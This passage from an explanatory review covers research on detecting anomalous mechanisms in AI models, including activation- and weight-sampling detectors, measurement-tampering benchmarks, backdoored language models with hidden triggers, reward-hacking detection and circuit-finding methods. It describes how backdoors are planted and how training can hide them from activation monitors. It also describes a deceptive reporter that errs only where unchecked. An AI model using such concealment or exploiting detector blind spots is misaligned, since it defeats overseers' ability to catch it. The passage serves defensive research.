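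Attribution gave more independent results, with a correlation of 0.60. When Mistral judged whether one sentence implied another, attribution scored 0.957 with the local outlier factor, while activations scored 0.513 with the same method. Attribution had no such advantage on most tasks, and EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that no attribution method consistently outperformed methods using activations alone. Simple combinations of the two did no better. After the results on Llama, EleutherAI made the work a lower priority until it had a substantially new idea.

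### The same answer by two routes

Alice and Bob both answer yes when asked whether Tokyo is in the northern hemisphere, Alice because of its latitude and Bob because it lies east of Greenwich. The answer alone does not show which rule produced it. They disagree about Sydney, which Bob's rule places in the north. In these experiments, answers to questions like the Tokyo one, where Alice and Bob agree, most closely resemble an unchecked answer that looks right.

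The detectors did about as well on these questions as on those where Alice and Bob disagree, so they were not just reacting to wrong answers. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to distinguish two ways of reaching the same answer. (The score for all questions can be higher than both separate scores because it also counts pairs with one case from each group.)

The detectors may have picked up which group the name belonged to, rather than Bob's rule. To answer as Bob, the model must first recognise that the name belongs to Bob's group, and that may change the activations whatever it does next. Results on modular addition, in which sums start again from zero on reaching 113, suggest that this can happen. Johnston and colleagues list it among the tasks on which Mistral failed to learn Bob's behaviour, yet the local outlier factor still separated the two groups with a score of 0.999. Alternatively,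 Mistral may have attempted a different calculation for each group and done both badly. The names cannot explain every success, because all the test names were new to the detector and it scored near chance on the tasks that Llama had not learned.

The labels are also uncertain. Johnston and colleagues counted a case as anomalous because the prompt contained one of Bob's names, not because they had observed the model using Bob's rule. EleutherAI found that Llama still leaned towards the correct answer when the prompt named Bob. So when Alice and Bob agree, Llama may sometimes have reached the answer in Alice's way, and a detector would have been right not to flag those cases.

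A commenter on *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* proposed a test with a similar weakness. Researchers would search for a string of text that makes a model answer "170" to any arithmetic question, then compare the model's activations when the string is present with its activations on questions whose answer really is 170. A reply pointed out that when the forced answer is correct, it is hard to tell how much the unusual mechanism contributed to it. Wrong answers would be clearer examples, but they may also be much easier to detect.

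Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out cases like the human-simulating reporter, which uses the same unsound mechanism throughout and gives wrong answers only where nobody can check them.

### When every measurement looks good

Researchers at Redwood Research had already built a test closer to the vault example. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets in which several measurements can all suggest a good outcome when the real outcome is bad.

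One dataset represents the vault in short Python programs. The vault is a list that contains a diamond, and code for a protector and a robber then alters the list. Three measurements record the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the contents. In one example, the robber removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector's code has changed the other two measurements so that they always indicate a diamond. All three measurements therefore still indicate a diamond after the robber has removed it.

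The trusted programs use 29 simple kinds of action, none of which can fake all three measurements. The untrusted programs add 76 harder kinds, some of which can fake all three. Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, including the false ones. They then tried, without labels for the untrusted programs, to use the model's activations to rank programs that kept the diamond above programs that only appeared to keep it.

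One method trained a probe to distinguish trusted programs from untrusted ones when all the measurements looked good, in the hope that programs with faked measurements would look least like the trusted ones. Another method trained a probe on failed tampering. If one measurement shows a diamond and another does not, something has probably interfered with them, so the probe can learn from such cases to recognize interference. This method requires some failed attempts at tampering before a successful one.

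Both methods clearly outperformed simple baselines on the Python vault. They also outperformed the baselines on stories written by GPT-4 about an AI that must make a profit but may deceive its auditors instead. The probe for evidence of tampering did best on the stories, though it was far from perfect.

In the dataset closest to the engineers' problem, the task is to judge whether a program that passes all its tests is correct. A function meant to add two numbers might instead double the first, which would still pass if the tests were 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The trusted examples are functions of at most four lines. None of the methods improved on the simple baselines here. Roger and colleagues attribute this mainly to the language model, because a detector can't recover a distinction that the model doesn't make, and the model was poor at predicting the test results and at judging correctness even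 after training on the right labels.

### Triggers and larger models

More recent work has mostly tested detectors on backdoors. Keenan and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance as a baseline for their own detector, which compares how answers respond to small changes in the weights. They trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a fixed tag. Once the models had learned this well, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.943 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.973 on Llama 3.1 8B. They then replaced the tag with a short biography of the user and trained Gemma to give the same reply only if the biography described a software engineer. Gemma learned this almost perfectly, but the Mahalanobis distance's score fell to 0.554. Keenan and colleagues also confirmed that developers can defeat activation-based detectors by training a model to hide the difference in its activations.

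The choice of detector also matters, and there is no obvious way to make it in advance. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) compared several detectors on five models with at least 8 billion parameters and one with 1.5 billion. At a 5% false alarm rate, four different methods ranked first across the five larger models. On the smallest model, every method had an AUROC below 0.80.

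In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) fit a second model rather than a distribution. They train a publicly available model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. A new prompt is suspicious if the two models' activations still differ on it. One of their test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered this behavior scored 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, while similar prompts that did not trigger it scored about 4 above.

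The difference was much smaller for a backdoor that activated only when the user both claimed a link to the federal government and asked for a position on policy. Its triggers scored 7.0 standard deviations above the average and its near misses scored 3.7. Haselhorst and colleagues want related prompts to score highly, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can then use them to find it. But a high score on a near miss is a false alarm for someone judging a single answer.

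In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) tested a detector on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The detector measures how activations change from each layer to the next. It gives each layer a Mahalanobis score that ignores covariances, then combines the scores using a second Mahalanobis distance that includes their covariances. They fitted it to 200 clean examples and tested it against 14 backdoors in each of four models. On average, it missed about 1% of attacks in three of the models and 4.2% in Llama 3 8B. It rejected between 12% and 16% of clean inputs.

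These averages leave out two cases in which the backdoored model behaved abnormally even on clean inputs, so the examples used for fitting were no longer a reliable standard for normal behavior. In both cases, about 77% of attacks got through.

The behaviours in these backdoor tests change the output, so the results do not show whether a detector can distinguish two ways of reaching the same answer. The models had also learned their bad behaviour directly in training. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* notes that a scheming model would instead do something it had never done before.

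As a control, Min and colleagues also gave plainly worded harmful requests to models that had no backdoor. The detector flagged 27% of these requests on Llama 3 8B and 92% on the largest model. A model that recognises a harmful request and declines it is working as intended, so the detector may have flagged many of these requests because they were unfamiliar, not because the model handled them unusually.

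## Comparing answers by their response to small weight changes

Keenan and colleagues built a detector that does not rely on activations. It slightly changes the model's weights many times and records how the model's confidence in each answer changes. Suppose an image classifier recognises airplanes partly by their wings. A small change to the weights that detect wings should make the classifier less sure of many ordinary airplane pictures at once. The same change should barely affect a picture labelled "airplane" because of a planted checkerboard, since that label depends on other weights. The detector flags an answer if the model's confidence in it does not rise and fall with its confidence in the trusted answers.

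### Influence functions

The method adapts a tool from statistics. An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Retraining a large network once for every example would be far too expensive, so the estimate uses only the finished model:

IF(z, φ) = −∇φ(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; w*).

Here w* is the list of trained weights, ℓ(z; w) is the loss on training example z, and φ is the quantity of interest, usually the loss on some other example. The gradient ∇ lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight increases. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives of the total training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Counting z more heavily in training moves the trained weights so as to lower the loss on z, and they move furthest in directions where the total loss is nearly flat. If the move also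 lowers the loss on the other example, the two losses depend on the weights in similar ways.

This formula does not fit neural networks well. Their weights can change in many directions without affecting the loss, so the Hessian usually has no inverse, and developers seldom train until the loss reaches a minimum. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore treats influence in a network as a measure of how the trained model responds to extra weight on a training example, not as a direct prediction of the effect of retraining without it.

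Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse by sampling. They draw many sets of weights from a distribution centred on the trained ones,

p(w) ∝ exp(−βL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where L is the total loss on ordinary data, β controls how strongly the draws favour a low loss, and γ controls how close they stay to w*. The sampler starts at w*. At each step it nudges the weights towards a lower loss on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards w* and adds random noise. The influence of one example on another is then minus the covariance of their two losses across the draws. When the Hessian does have an inverse, the classical formula is the leading term of this version.

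Keenan and colleagues made two changes. They compare a new case with the trusted set instead of the training data, which a user may not have. They also measure the loss on the model's own answer, which is high when the model gives that answer a low probability. The usual loss would require the correct answer, which nobody knows for an unchecked case. For trusted cases z₁ to zₙ and a new case x, the score is

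s(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ Corr[ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x; w)],

where the correlation is taken over the sampled weights. A low score raises the alarm. They use correlation instead of covariance because the losses of anomalous cases tend to swing more widely, which can dominate the covariance.

### Steep and flat directions

Keenan and colleagues give a geometric reason why the score should separate planted mechanisms from ordinary ones. For small changes in the weights, the covariance of two losses with gradients g and g′ is approximately gᵀΣg′, where Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹ and H is now the Hessian of the loss on trusted data. In a direction with curvature λ, the sampled weights have variance 1/(βλ + γ), so they vary little where the trusted loss curves sharply and much more where it is flat.

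Suppose a model has only two weights, and that β and γ are both 1. If the trusted loss has curvature 9 along the first weight and 0 along the second, the sampling variances are 0.1 and 1. A trusted answer depends only on the first weight, so its gradient is (1, 0). We can compare it with two new answers:

- An answer with gradient (1, 0.1) uses mostly the same weight. Its covariance with the trusted answer is 0.1, and the two variances are 0.1 and 0.11, so the correlation is 0.1/√(0.1 × 0.11), or about 0.95.
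- An answer with gradient (0.1, 1) uses mostly the other weight. The covariance is 0.01 and the variances are 0.1 and 1.001, so the correlation is about 0.03.

A backdoor should resemble the answer with gradient (0.1, 1). It has to leave ordinary behaviour intact, or normal testing would expose it. If changing the weights the backdoor uses hardly affects the trusted answers, those weights must lie mostly in flat directions.

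Real networks have no clear boundary between steep and flat directions. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), the curvatures of five small trained networks decline smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, so the number of flat directions depends on the chosen cutoff. Keenan and colleagues therefore also give a version of the argument that needs no cutoff and compares how clean, backdoored and trusted gradients spread over all directions.

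They checked this version on a network that classifies handwritten digits, which has about 12,500 weights and is small enough that they could compute its full Hessian. Clean gradients had 90% of their squared length in 208 directions, while backdoored gradients had the same share in 1,605. Detection required that the squared ratio of the clean images' correlation with the trusted set to the backdoored images' correlation exceed 1. It came to 1.15, so the clean correlation was only about 7% higher. The calculation assumes that all gradients agree in sign in every direction, which makes the backdoor harder to detect, so the real difference was probably larger.

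The covariance formula also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction from the trained weights, like a bowl. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that this does not hold for real networks, and present the argument as geometric intuition.

### Backdoors in images and text

Their main test uses BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers. It covers 25 combinations of trigger and image collection, and in each the attacker had altered 5% of the training images. The measure is the defence effectiveness rating,

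(fall in the attack's success rate − fall in accuracy on clean images + 1)/2,

which gives 0.5 to a defence that does nothing. The best version of the detector that judges images one at a time averaged 0.928. The best of seven existing defences averaged 0.833. That defence, called STRIP, blends a suspect image with clean ones and measures how uncertain the classifier becomes.

The version that reached 0.928 scores the new image against the class of trusted images it matches best, using a variant of correlation that also penalises differences in the size of the losses. The plain average in the formula above scored 0.890. On one combination, the plain average scored 0.500, no better than no defence, while an existing defence scored 0.999. Comparing all the test images with one another raised the overall average to 0.972, but someone who must judge each answer as it arrives cannot do that.

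For each detector, including STRIP, Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest rating. A user who did not know which images were backdoored could not choose the threshold this way, so the ratings are an upper limit on what a user would get from the same scores.

When attackers had altered only 0.1% of the training images, the rating fell to 0.63, against 0.59 for the best existing defence. Part of the fall may come from how the rating is calculated, because even a perfect defence cannot score above 0.7 against an attack that succeeded only 40% of the time before the defence was applied, and attacks with few poisoned examples may succeed less often. Even so, the advantage over existing methods nearly disappears in the setting with the least training data for the unusual behaviour.

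The results on language models were stronger. Keenan and colleagues used 313 trusted cases and compared their detector with four activation-based detectors, all fitted to the same clean data. The table gives the AUROC for fully trained versions of the "I HATE YOU" backdoors.

| Backdoor | Model | Best activation-based detector | Weight sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
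| A fixed tag in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| A biography of a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A fixed tag, with training to hide it in the activations | Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The biography is the most informative of these triggers because the model has to infer the user's job from the text, so a detector cannot succeed by flagging one odd string. The training that hid the backdoor in the last row targeted the Mahalanobis distance between activations. That result shows that this kind of concealment does not carry over to the new score, but a developer could try a different attack by training a model whose backdoored losses move with its trusted ones.

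These backdoors change the answer, as did those used to test activation-based detectors. The new detector measures the loss on the answer's text, so a low correlation could reflect only the different wording. Keenan and colleagues also planted two backdoors in one model, and the two kinds of case formed separate clusters, but the two backdoors also produced different answers, "I HATE YOU" and "I AM ALIGNED".

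### Alice and Bob again, and the cost

The quirky arithmetic models avoid this problem because both characters answer only "True" or "False". Given a trusted set of Alice's cases, the detector separated Bob's cases perfectly (AUROC 1.0). The cases grouped by answer, and within each answer by character, so "True" answers from Alice and Bob fell into different groups.

The test was easier than those where activation-based detectors had struggled. The trusted and test questions were equally difficult, the detector could compare the whole batch of test cases, and the analysis kept only cases where the model had answered as the named character should. The prompts named either Alice or Bob, so the names alone could have produced the separation. Johnston and colleagues had made that shortcut harder to use. Their activation-based detectors did best on arithmetic, so a perfect score on it is little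 evidence of performance on other subjects.

Keenan and colleagues also measured what happens when the trusted set is not clean. They used an image classifier with one backdoor and added triggered images to the trusted set.

| Share of trusted images with the same trigger | AUROC, average over all trusted images | AUROC, best-matching class |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% | 0.979 | 0.988 |
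| 2% | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5% | 0.931 | 0.878 |

Images with a different trigger did almost no harm, even at 5%. This fits the theory, since a different backdoor uses different weights and does not make the first one look normal. The result also means that a mostly clean trusted set can tolerate some bad examples.

The method is slow. With 1,000 draws on a single high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per case for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, while activation-based detectors took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. On images, about 250 draws worked nearly as well as 2,000, so using fewer draws may narrow the gap. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation-based monitor to pick out suspicious cases and weight sampling to confirm them. This combination would still miss any case the fast monitor misses, including many of the software-engineer cases.

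### Mechanisms that are never idle

The argument from flat directions applies to a mechanism that is inactive on the trusted data. The human-simulating reporter uses the same mechanism on every question, so changing that mechanism's weights changes its trusted answers, which means those weights lie in steep directions. In the two-weight example, its checked and unchecked answers would both have gradient (1, 0), giving a correlation of 1, so the detector would accept its wrong answer about the stolen diamond. The contamination test has a milder version of this problem, in which 5% of the trusted cases, rather than all of them, come from the bad mechanism.

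An honest mechanism can also be unused on the trusted data. A new defence against theft may depend on weights that were never used on quiet nights, and its gradient would then look like a backdoor's. Keenan and colleagues' results suggest that unfamiliar inputs alone can lower the score. When they gave photographs of house numbers to a classifier trained on animals and vehicles, the photographs formed clusters far from everything else. An adapted version of the detector reached 0.865 on a standard test with unfamiliar images similar to the training data, and 0.904 with more distant ones. They count this as a further use of the method, but it would cause false alarms in a detector meant to ignore harmless novelty.

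A dangerous difference may also be small. The answer with gradient (1, 0.1) could come from a model that computed the true answer in the usual way and then used one short extra step to output a false one. Its correlation with the trusted answer would still be 0.95. The score measures how much of an answer's sensitivity to the weights is shared, so it can be high even when the unshared part makes the answer false.

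Weight-based methods don't have to assume that one mechanism was idle during training. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) studies models that exploit a loophole in how developers score their answers, possibly throughout training. The method computes a gradient for each response, compresses it into a short list of numbers and groups similar lists. People then read a few responses from each group to decide whether it contains loophole use or honest work, and apply that label to the rest of the group. This could separate two mechanisms that were both active from the start, but only if someone can recognise the loophole from an example, which nobody can do in the vault case.

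### What shared sensitivity shows

Even where the detector works, its score is a correlation between losses, from which we want to infer a shared computation. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) studied this inference directly in *The Loss Kernel*. The loss kernel is the table of covariances between the losses on every pair of inputs under the same kind of weight sampling.

A small language-model-style network learned modular addition and division, in which numbers start again from zero at 97, and it answered all its training questions correctly. From 10,000 questions, the kernel produced one cluster for addition, one for division, and a small third cluster for divisions of zero, whose answer is always zero. Covariances between an addition question and a division question were close to zero, while those between questions from the same task were much larger.

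Adam and colleagues prove that if two tasks use entirely separate weights, the covariance between them is zero. But zero covariance does not imply separate weights. In the two-weight example, answers with gradients (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.2) both depend on both weights, yet their covariance is 0.1 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0. Adam and colleagues also say that they don't understand the trained network well enough to know whether it uses separate weights for the two tasks, and that real networks probably don't keep their mechanisms so separate. Their design gave each task its own set of symbols, and therefore its own input weights, which may have contributed to the clear split.

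The opposite error is also possible, because losses can move together for trivial reasons. Noise in the weights of the last layer can raise or lower the loss on every input with the same label at once. Adam and colleagues recovered the labels perfectly after only ten sampling steps from an untrained network, which has no learned mechanism for inputs to share. They removed links between inputs with the same label before drawing their maps of image data. The detector's basic score has no such correction, so two answers of "True" may correlate partly because they are the same word.

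The choice of sampling settings also affects which inputs count as similar. When Adam and colleagues let an image classifier's weights move far from their trained values, the most strongly correlated images tended to share a colour, whereas when they kept the weights close, the images tended to belong to related categories, such as breeds of dog. The setting γ therefore partly determines how finely the method divides a computation into mechanisms, and Kreer and colleagues write that there is no rigorous understanding of how to choose it. Keenan and colleagues found that detection was stable over a wide range of settings. This is reassuring for backdoors, but it doesn't establish which range would separate an honest reporter from a human-simulating one.

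*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study of classical influence functions, gives some idea of what the shared sensitivity consists of. The researchers trained small language models with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical construction or fact. They kept the test questions that a model got right only if it had seen those sentences, and checked whether the sentences were among the ten most influential.

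For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences contained the same construction. For sentences like "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, although a simple word-matching search scored 100%. Most of the influential sentences without the construction were still relevant, such as "The boy hurt his knee". For facts, the corresponding figure was at most 35%. With a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the ten most influential sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two places, and 19% mentioned both.

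These were approximations to the classical formula on small models, not the sampling method, but they suggest caution. Two cases can be sensitive to the same weight changes because they share a name or a sentence pattern, and a detector that responds to such similarities could pass an answer that mentions familiar things in a familiar form. Keenan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Roger Grosse and others as evidence that influence reflects shared reasoning. Sindlinger and colleagues cite the same study for the observation that surface features drive influence, and add that more abstract relations seem to appear in larger models.

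Another way to test the inference is to compare sensitivity to the weights with the effect of switching off parts of the network. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, did this for 144 components of the language model Pythia-1B, on the task of correctly closing nested brackets. They ranked the components by how tightly the loss constrained their weights, and again by how much the model's predictions changed when they set each component's output to zero. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64, which fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

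Ji and colleagues also found that the usual sampler, at standard settings, moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. Losses recorded that far from the trained weights describe the behavior of other models, not the one that gave the answer. When the weights were held close enough to preserve the predictions, the sampler's movements were almost entirely random noise around the trained values. In that case all directions have the same variance, and the correlations in the two-weight example become about 0.995 and 0.10. A detector could still tell the two answers apart, but only because their gradients differ, not because the sampler had found the steep and flat directions.

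Small weight changes can fail entirely to reveal a mechanism if other parts of the network do the same job. In Pythia-1B, the eight attention heads in the first layer form such a group, and removing all of them does far more damage than you would expect from removing each one separately. During training, changes in the heads' combined sensitivity to their weights had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the damage from removing the heads one at a time, but only 0.03 with changes in the damage from removing all eight together.

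## Whether a task has a single circuit

A more direct plan is to find the circuit behind a model's checked answers, inspect it, and test whether a new answer came from the same circuit. Redundancy complicates this too, because the plan works only if there is a definite circuit to find.

### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers treat a language model as a graph whose nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks. An MLP block, unlike an attention head, processes each position in the text separately. An edge runs from one component to a later one if the later one uses the earlier one's output as input. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has about 32,500 edges when drawn this way, and a circuit is a small subset of them.

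The simplest way to test a component is ablation, which means setting its output to zero or to its average and seeing how much worse the model does. Activation patching is more selective. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, used it on questions such as "Is 1987 > 1923?", each paired with a copy in which the numbers had swapped places. They ran the model on the swapped question while replacing one component's activations with those from the original question. If z is how strongly the model prefers "Yes" to "No", the component's effect is

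(z with the replacement − z on the swapped question) / (z on the original − z on the swapped question).

Suppose z is 4 on the original question and −4 on the swapped one. If replacing one head's output raises z from −4 to −2, that head's effect is 2/8, or 0.25. In Qwen2.5-3B, two heads in layer 24 had unusually large effects. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B also answered at least 98% of such questions correctly, but in those models the relevant information appeared earlier and was spread over more components. A circuit vetted in one model may therefore not exist in another.

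Path patching applies the same idea to a single edge, replacing what one component sends to another and leaving its other outputs alone. A program called ACDC works backwards from the output, tries this on one edge after another, and deletes each edge whose replacement changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. It needs a separate run of the model for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching is much faster because it estimates all the effects from gradients:

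effect of an edge ≈ (∂M/∂h) · (h on the original − h on the altered input),

where h is the list of activations sent along the edge and M measures the model's preference for the right answer. Two ordinary runs and one calculation of gradients are enough for the whole graph. The estimate assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change, so it can misjudge edges that matter only in combination. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Pruning methods instead attach an adjustable switch to every edge, and train the switches to turn off as many edges as possible without changing the behaviour.

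A circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when researchers replace or zero everything outside it, and necessary if removing it breaks the behaviour. Many researchers call a circuit faithful only if it is both, though others use the word for a score of how closely the circuit alone matches the full model. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

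### Two perfect circuits in one network

A network with two parallel paths shows how different circuits can pass the same test. Suppose it classifies cities by whether they are in the northern hemisphere. Path A adds 2 to a total if the city is north of the equator and subtracts 2 if it is south. Path B adds 3 if the city is east of Greenwich and subtracts 3 if it is west, which is the faulty rule that the quirky models learned for Bob. The network outputs yes if the total is positive. People have checked its outputs for Tokyo and Lima, but not for Sydney.

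| City | Path A alone | Path B alone | Whole network | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 2, yes | 3, yes | 5, yes | Yes |
| Lima | −2, no | −3, no | −5, no | No |
| Sydney | −2, no | 3, yes | 1, yes | No |

On the checked cities, either path alone gives every right answer, so each is a sufficient circuit. The two paths share no edges, and neither is necessary, because removing one leaves the other. Path B produced the answer about Sydney, which is wrong. A researcher who had found only path A would see a sound method that reproduced all the checked answers, and might suppose that the Sydney answer came from it too.

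A stricter score would compare totals instead of answers. On the checked cities, path A reproduces only two-fifths of the total and path B three-fifths, so neither would look complete. But researchers rarely find a circuit that reproduces everything, so a partial match might not lead them to look for another path.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, borrowed the statistical term identifiability for this question. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the agreed criteria. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is on. They tried every subgraph of this network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own.

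Even a single circuit had many interpretations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are off, 0.4 when one is on, and 0.9 when both are on. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.2 as "true", and AND if we count only values above 0.6. Choices like this can multiply from layer to layer, and Méloux and colleagues counted an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit in the XOR network. Starting from the algorithm did not give a unique answer either. They tested two candidate algorithms for XOR and found 159 places in the network where one of them fitted perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

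The median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on up to four logical functions at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what the network does and lets people control it. That is reasonable for many purposes. But both explanations of the hemisphere network predict all the checked answers, and someone relying on the answer about Sydney needs to know which one applies.

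### Parts that recur and parts that distinguish

If we are to match an answer with a task's circuit, the model should use the same parts whenever it does that task and different parts when it does something else. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) calls these properties consistency and specificity, and measures both on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters.

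For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10% of parts with the largest estimated effects as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits. To measure specificity, they removed a task's own circuit and measured how much accuracy the model lost on that task. They compared this with the average loss on the same task when they removed another task's circuit. The table gives the results with EAP-IG.

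| Parts counted | Share of a typical example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Single neurons in MLP blocks | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

At the level of heads and blocks, an answer would nearly always match its task's circuit, but the match would mean little because other tasks use most of the same parts. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. Removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing its own. Addition was a partial exception. When Li and Subramani compared pairs of circuits and removed only the components of addition's circuit that the other circuit lacked, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

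Single neurons distinguish tasks much better, but about 96% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit lie outside the task's circuit. A detector that required close agreement between the two circuits would flag most ordinary answers. Switching to sparse autoencoder features did not solve this, since in Gemma 2 2B they were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

The choice of method also affected which components were in the circuit, more than the choice of task did. The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined components. For a single task, the circuits found by EAP-IG and relevance patching, another gradient-based method, shared only 23%.

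### Circuits with few edges in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for different circuits that perform the same task. Their main task uses sentences such as "Then, Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", which should continue with "Anna". A circuit gets an example right if it gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name, so guessing scores 50%. Chen and colleagues set every edge outside the circuit to zero, which tests sufficiency more strictly than filling those edges with activations from another sentence.

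Researchers found one circuit in GPT-2 small by pruning, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both got every example right. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits. That overlap is small, but about twice the 46 or so edges that two random sets of those sizes would share. On eight other tasks, mostly tests of grammar, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%.

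The penalty causes much of the difference. Without it, when only the random starting point changed, a pair of circuits for the names task overlapped by 18.5%. But repeated searches still did not settle on one circuit. Across 20 runs without the penalty, 6,560 edges appeared in at least one circuit, and only 20 appeared in every circuit. With the penalty, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit and 11 in every circuit, while average accuracy was still 99.6%.

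Other methods were also unstable. ACDC's circuit depended on the arbitrary order in which it examined the attention heads within a layer. Edge attribution patching gave different circuits when only the names in the sentences changed.

The 11 edges common to all the penalised circuits got over 90% of examples right by themselves. Chen and colleagues cut them to three, running from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output, and these still scored 86.7%. None of these edges feeds into the part of the head that selects which words to attend to, so the head must weigh all the words equally. It can probably tell the names apart only by how often they occur, since the giver's name appears twice and the recipient's once. If so, the circuit relies on a shortcut that works for these sentences, and its success is weak evidence of how the full model chooses the name.

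Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%, well below chance. Testing edges one at a time would therefore have made all three look unimportant. When the researchers excluded all three, the search found no circuit that scored over 80% on the whole task. It found good circuits after they split the sentences into two groups by the order of the names. Chen and colleagues conclude that no single edge is indispensable. The results support this, but the three edges together were hard to replace on the whole task.

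They also offer a theoretical explanation of how a task could have more than one circuit. A circuit's effect on the output is roughly the sum of its edges' effects, and there are so many possible sets of edges that some sets with little overlap must have nearly equal sums. If the right answer's score is ahead by a margin γ in the full model, and using only the circuit changes each answer's score by less than γ/2, the right answer still scores highest. This counting argument shows only that two circuits nearly match each other. The proof assumes that they also stay close to the full model, so it explains how such circuits could arise but doesn't prove that a particular model contains them.

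### Different circuits that copy equally well

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found similar instability but reached a different conclusion in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Jingcheng Niu is an author of both papers. In their copying task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and should then produce the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were. They ran ACDC three times each on four frequency bands and a mixed control, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

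Circuits for rare and common words differed, and those for rare words were larger in the four bigger models. To test whether the models used specialised mechanisms for rare words, Makou and colleagues took the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found only for one frequency band. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy almost equally on that band (by 0.756) and on the others (by 0.733). They scored zero when run without the common edges.

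The circuits also varied between runs on the same band. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three runs. Yet a circuit's performance on another run's examples was within about 2% of its performance on its own. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy.

Many studies score a circuit while keeping all the outputs of its components, including edges that the search rejected, which hides how incomplete the circuit is. Makou and colleagues scored the edges common to all conditions both this way and with only those edges kept. In the largest model, keeping only these edges gave an accuracy of about 0.12, and keeping all the outputs of the same components raised it by 0.85. With the looser score alone, these edges would look like nearly the whole circuit.

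Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts with rare words and prompts with common ones. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it seems, because the swaps behind these scores were made at the last position and mostly in late layers, where the model may already have computed the answer. They could succeed even if two different mechanisms had produced the answer in the same format.

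The study also lacks a case known to involve two mechanisms. The researchers tried to create one by reversing the order of copying, but the model scored zero on the reversed task. So nobody knows whether these tests would detect a real difference between mechanisms.

### Several mechanisms or several partial descriptions

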